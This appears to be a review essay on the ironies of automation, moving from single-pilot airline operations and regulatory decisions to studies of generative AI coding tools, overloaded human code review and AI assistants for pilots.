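In single-pilot operations there is no second pilot to wake, and Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *D-8 Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, reviewed the options for replacing one. A flight attendant or other employee could train as a backup, but would have trouble staying proficient, and a cargo flight would have to carry an extra person. An operator on the ground could help several flights and concentrate on one when needed. This depends on a secure radio link, and the operator might go from boredom to overload as suddenly as a pilot. Giving every flight its own ground operator would avoid some of these problems, but the airline would still have to pay two people per flight.

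The remaining option is automation. If the only pilot becomes incapacitated during takeoff or landing, the aircraft has to detect this almost at once, then choose an airport and land by itself. Rutten and colleagues reason that such an aircraft must be capable of nearly autonomous flight. The pilot would mostly monitor it and make decisions when something unforeseen happened. This is an extreme form of the leftover job Bainbridge described, with long periods of inactivity and sudden demands for judgment that nobody could automate.

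The second pilot's value as a backup is well documented. US records from 1980 to 1989 include 51 cases in which an airline pilot became incapacitated, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely each time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in flights with one pilot. These numbers do not give the risk per flight. The small aircraft in the second group also lacked modern emergency systems, which can now land some small aircraft automatically if the pilot cannot fly.

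Single-pilot jets already exist. The HondaJet may fly with one pilot if the autopilot and certain checklists are available. To certify an airliner for one pilot, a manufacturer would have to satisfy rule 25.1523, which requires a crew large enough for safe operation. It would have to show that one person could handle all the crew's basic tasks, from steering to command decisions, in every phase of flight. EASA would also have to change its operating rule to allow this. A small jet's record would not be enough to show that a single-pilot airliner is safe enough, because regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, which carry far fewer people.

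*FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation 500-series jets, affecting about 1,250 aircraft. The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions, according to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026). The decision was therefore partly a response to operators breaking the rules, and is not clear evidence that one pilot cannot handle the workload. By October, the FAA's administrator supported looking for another way to approve single-pilot flights, possibly through certified modifications to the aircraft, according to *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026).

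### Manufacturers, unions and regulators

Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of the cruise proposal, according to Travel Tomorrow. Airbus argued that its new technology would let crews organize their time in the cockpit better during cruise. Rutten and colleagues list Airbus's design aims in their single-pilot report. They include detecting drowsiness, simplifying the cockpit and giving pilots more help with failures. These aims are also sensible for a crew of two.

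Pilots' unions accept that last point but reject the rest. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, told the UN aviation agency's assembly that automation can make a two-pilot cockpit safer but cannot compensate for a missing pilot. The US pilots' union ALPA reprinted *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025), in which four aviation medicine specialists describe the two-pilot cockpit as one of the main safeguards against risk.

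The unions also acknowledge that they have jobs to protect. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and the first step toward cutting staff across aviation. Rutten and colleagues described the cruise proposal as a way to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights. However, they expected no economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer hours, and they found no sign of plans to do so. Without that change, airlines would pay for new equipment and training but gain little.

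*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030 before the study ended. After the results came out, EASA described single-pilot operations as "not foreseeable in the next decade." Airbus acknowledged the findings and said that pilots would "remain at the heart of operations." *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (AFM.aero, 2025) reports both statements, though its headline is stronger than EASA's statement.

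EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology in normal two-pilot flying before anyone uses it to justify a smaller crew. Airlines could then collect evidence on workload, false alarms and failures while a second pilot is there to catch mistakes. That evidence would not show how a pilot behaves after two hours alone, so further trials would still be necessary. The rules for these "smart cockpits" may take a while, because EASA's 2026 plan lists work on them as on hold.

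## Applying the cockpit findings to generative AI tools

Researchers now also use cockpit studies to explain why people struggle with software that drafts text and code. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) argue that people using generative AI tools face problems that pilots and plant operators had decades earlier. They reviewed user studies, many of programmers using GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code as a person typed.

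Simkute and colleagues describe four ways generative AI tools can waste time. People shift from writing to checking the tool's output. They take on new work, such as wording prompts and repairing the output. Suggestions interrupt them. The tools also make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. The researchers call this "task-complexity polarization" and treat it as another name for clumsy automation.

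The programming studies partly supported the last point. Programmers trusted Copilot most with short, repetitive code. The most successful users first broke a problem into small pieces, but Copilot did not help with this harder part of the work. Longer suggestions might have helped more with difficult problems, but they were more likely to contain errors, which programmers found hard to spot in code they had not written. In an experiment by Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, people using Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than people using ordinary autocomplete, and those who did finish were no faster.

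### Hard tasks and busy periods

Simkute and colleagues present their term as more precise than "clumsy automation," but it means something different. Wiener's term refers to when the work arrives, not how difficult it is. If a programmer has a free afternoon to fix a difficult bug, a tool that makes the bug harder to find is unhelpful but not clumsy in Wiener's sense. It would be clumsy only if it added work when the programmer was already busy.

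The idea is closer to a remark by Bainbridge, who wrote that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. But automation can also make a hard task easier. Bainbridge cited a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which the effect depended on the kind of difficulty. Pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. In emergencies involving the aircraft itself, they reported planning more, perhaps because they did not have to fly at the same time.

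### The two cockpit examples

Simkute and colleagues propose clear task allocation as one remedy, meaning that users should know which tasks the AI is doing and which are theirs. They cite two aviation results in support, but both differ from those in the original experiments.

The first is that "reducing pilots' workflow to a single loop" improved performance in a cockpit simulator, because pilots did not have to deal with the automation during demanding tasks. Simkute and colleagues give no source for this. It resembles Ephrath and Young's findings, but they found that people noticed failures sooner by hand only in a simple tracking task. In the cockpit simulator, people noticed failures sooner with an autopilot. The 2024 version combines the single loop from one result with the simulator from the other, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the pilots did better with less automation.

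The second example, attributed to Chu and Rouse, is that workload fell when the computer took some tasks and the operator dealt with the queue by hand. The workload claim is right, since the students found the work less effortful with the computer's help. But the description suggests a fixed division, with the queue left to the person, whereas in the experiment the computer took tasks from the student's queue once it had grown long enough.

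Bainbridge's review is a likely source of the confusion, because it reports both of Ephrath and Young's results in one sentence, which makes them easy to confuse. Simkute and colleagues' passage on task allocation cites Chu and Rouse, Enstrom and Rouse, and Sinaiko, all of whom Bainbridge cites in the same paragraph as that sentence.

Other passages by Simkute and colleagues follow Bainbridge closely. Bainbridge wrote that operators following advice react more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than those who work out the sequence of actions themselves. Simkute and colleagues make the same point in similar words but cite a 2015 article on multitasking and interruptions. They then discuss how feedback helps people correct errors, citing the same two works as Bainbridge in the same order. This evidence is circumstantial, and they may also have read the original experiments.

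Sinaiko's remark that air defense operators overrode the computer more often when they were busy seems to have changed more when applied to generative AI. Simkute and colleagues write that users of generative AI let it run continuously during simple tasks but "stepped in and overrode" it during complex ones. The programming studies they discuss describe people editing, deleting and switching off suggestions, but do not establish that people did this more often as their workload rose.

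Both cockpit examples are in the February 2024 preprint. Simkute and colleagues published the article in the *International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction* that October. Its abstract still lists clear task allocation as a remedy but mentions neither example, so it doesn't show whether they corrected the examples.

The general advice does not depend on these examples. Enstrom and Rouse had already given it, and Gluckman's experiment on shared monitoring supports it.

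The errors matter more for deciding how users and AI should divide the work. Simkute and colleagues suggest that users decide in advance, for example by having the AI write repetitive code but only help with planning on complex problems. They want the division to reflect each one's strengths and weaknesses, which is the reasoning behind the Fitts list. Bainbridge had called that approach insufficient. Chu and Rouse's experiment supports a different arrangement, in which automation helps when a person's work piles up.

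### Who checks the code

If AI writes more of the code, someone still has to decide whether it is good enough to use. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a mid-sized software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

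The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, partly because there were more developers. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

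The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume roughly shows where the extra work went.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
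| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that reviewers commented on grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. People either approved most of the additional pull requests without comment or did not review them at all. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from 19 to 84 percent.

As in the cockpit research, automating a task left people with the work of checking it, and when there was too much to check, they checked less thoroughly or not at all. Like Chu and Rouse, the company responded by giving the computer part of a queue that people could not keep up with. But Chu and Rouse's computer was always right, whereas an AI reviewer has to judge whether code is good and may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote it.

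Review also became slower for some changes. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that AI-authored ones took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to a final decision. These pull requests did not go through more rounds of revision, so the delay does not seem to come from authors redoing the work.

### Results that do not fit

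The clearest difficulty for the analogy is that Simkute and colleagues set out to explain lost productivity, but output at this company doubled. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come simply from splitting work into smaller pieces. Developers were also active on about one more day a month, but this accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

AI adoption may not have caused all of the increase, because developers chose when to start using the tools. He and colleagues estimate that adoption raised a developer's output by an average of 14 to 42 percent over the period, depending on the statistical method. The two lowest estimates were not statistically significant at the usual level. They think these methods understate an effect that grows with experience. For a developer with the amount of AI use typical of April 2026, their preferred estimate is an increase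 of about 46 percent.

With the amount of AI use typical of April 2026, the estimated number of bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, new features to 2.1 times, and routine maintenance, such as updating tests and documentation, to 1.9 times. If AI mostly made easy tasks easier, maintenance should have grown fastest. The classification relied mainly on the titles of pull requests, which AI tools write differently from people, and a new feature is not always hard to build. Even so, the result does not support the idea that AI helped only with chores.

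The results by age of code fit Simkute's argument better. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, which was not statistically significant. He and colleagues connect this to a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, in which experienced open-source developers were 19 percent slower with AI. Older code may be harder for an AI to work with because much of what matters about it is not written down. But the company's newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. A smaller gain in output also doesn't show that AI made the work harder.

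The drop in human review also did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures could miss security flaws or code that works now but is hard to change later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites mixed evidence on maintaining AI-written code. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, found that people and tools later change agent-written code more often than human-written code. But a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues found that code written with AI help was no harder for other developers to extend.

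### From more code to more releases

The company's data end when code is merged. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effects further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. They studied autocomplete, agents that edit code while the developer supervises, and agents that work on their own and return a finished pull request.

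Developers who adopted all three produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many releases (versions packaged for users).

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with more work, such as review. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and the work available at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

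G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1 percent more from the previous stage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of review and other work. A value near zero means it hardly can. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

Suppose θ is 0.5. Doubling the amount of code then raises the next stage's output by 21 percent, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 percent. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26 percent, because people would have no more time to review it. The cockpit aid for late runway changes had the same limitation, since the pilot still had to do the checking after the aid removed the typing.

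A bottleneck differs from clumsy automation because a stage that AI does not speed up limits the benefit but may not add work for the people there. The doubled load on reviewers at He's company is closer to clumsy automation than the gap between code and releases is.

The gap may have other causes. AI can write longer code than a task needs, and people may start more projects that they never intend to release. Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the same pattern they wanted to explain, so the estimate is not independent evidence that human review holds releases back. The figures on reviewers from He are more direct evidence, but they come from one company.

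Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch had not. Poor quality could explain this, but so could the difficulty of getting anyone to notice a new app, which giving reviewers more time would not solve.

### Where the comparison with pilots breaks down

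A programmer can usually pause, unlike a pilot, and can leave a doubtful change until the next day or undo it later if it causes trouble. At the worst point in He's study, one in ten pull requests with written human comments took more than about 114 hours from the first commit to a decision, while the pilot in the runway example had 180 seconds. Overload in a software company therefore tends to cause delays and less careful review rather than an immediate loss of control.

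People may not pause even when they can. The company's target counted merged pull requests and did not measure review quality, and reviewers responded to the extra volume mainly by approving them without comment. Unlike a pilot short of time, who has to skip some checks, reviewers could have kept their standards and let the queue grow, but that would have made the target harder to reach.

Some programming does have deadlines measured in minutes. Suppose a website is down, and a programmer who knows the code could repair it by hand in 10 minutes. An AI tool drafts a repair in one minute, but the programmer needs 12 minutes to understand it and make sure it is safe. On an ordinary day, the programmer could do other work first and check the draft later, but during the outage the tool would make the repair three minutes slower. That would be clumsy automation in Wiener's sense. Neither He and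 colleagues nor Demirer and colleagues compared busy and quiet periods this way, so their results don't show how common it is.

The benefit and the extra work may also go to different people. In the cockpit, the same two pilots set up the automation, check it and deal with the consequences. In a software company, a developer can save an hour writing a change while a colleague spends longer reviewing it. Measuring only the developers who write changes would overstate the tool's benefit to the team, while measuring only reviewers would understate it.

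The 2024 argument also rests on much weaker AI. Most of the programming studies that Simkute and colleagues discuss date from 2021 to 2023. The agents in Demirer's study can edit many files, run tests and correct their own mistakes before a person sees the result. The finding that Copilot often failed at moderately difficult tasks is therefore out of date, and so is the advice to reserve AI for repetitive code. Dividing tasks by current ability stops working well as AI improves. The study by He covers more capable models, but it ends in April 2026, and newer models have come out since.

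Reviewers still have to decide how much to check as models improve. Better models make fewer mistakes, so each change may need less review, but they also produce more changes. In Parasuraman's experiments, people monitored automation poorly when its reliability was constant. It is hard to tell from pull requests whether reviewers of AI-written code become complacent in the same way, because an approval without comments could follow a careful reading or no reading at all.

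### AI assistants for pilots

Aviation researchers have started to test similar ideas on pilots. In the summer of 2025, the German aerospace center studied a "teaming display" with 19 commercial pilots in a simulator (DLR, 2025). The display lists the tasks waiting in the cockpit and shows whether the pilot or an assistance system should do each one. It can assign tasks automatically, for example based on the pilot's performance, but the pilot can change the assignment. The display resembles Chu and Rouse's status line combined with adaptive allocation, and the study is a more direct test of clear task allocation than any of the programming studies.

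That autumn, 21 commercial pilots tried AIR-DA, a digital assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing, in the same simulator. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the study examined how the assistant affects pilots' workload and awareness of the situation, and how much they need to know about the AI to trust it. Stanford (2026) describes another assistant, which helps pilots diagnose problems in an emergency. Its developer tested it in a simulator and then in a Learjet 25.

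DLR's *DARWIN*, which describes the project behind the teaming display, states that flight trials confirmed a related AI copilot can reduce workload. However, the reduction could come mostly from the cruise. To find out whether the AI copilot also helps on a busy approach, researchers would have to measure workload there and include trials in which it is wrong.
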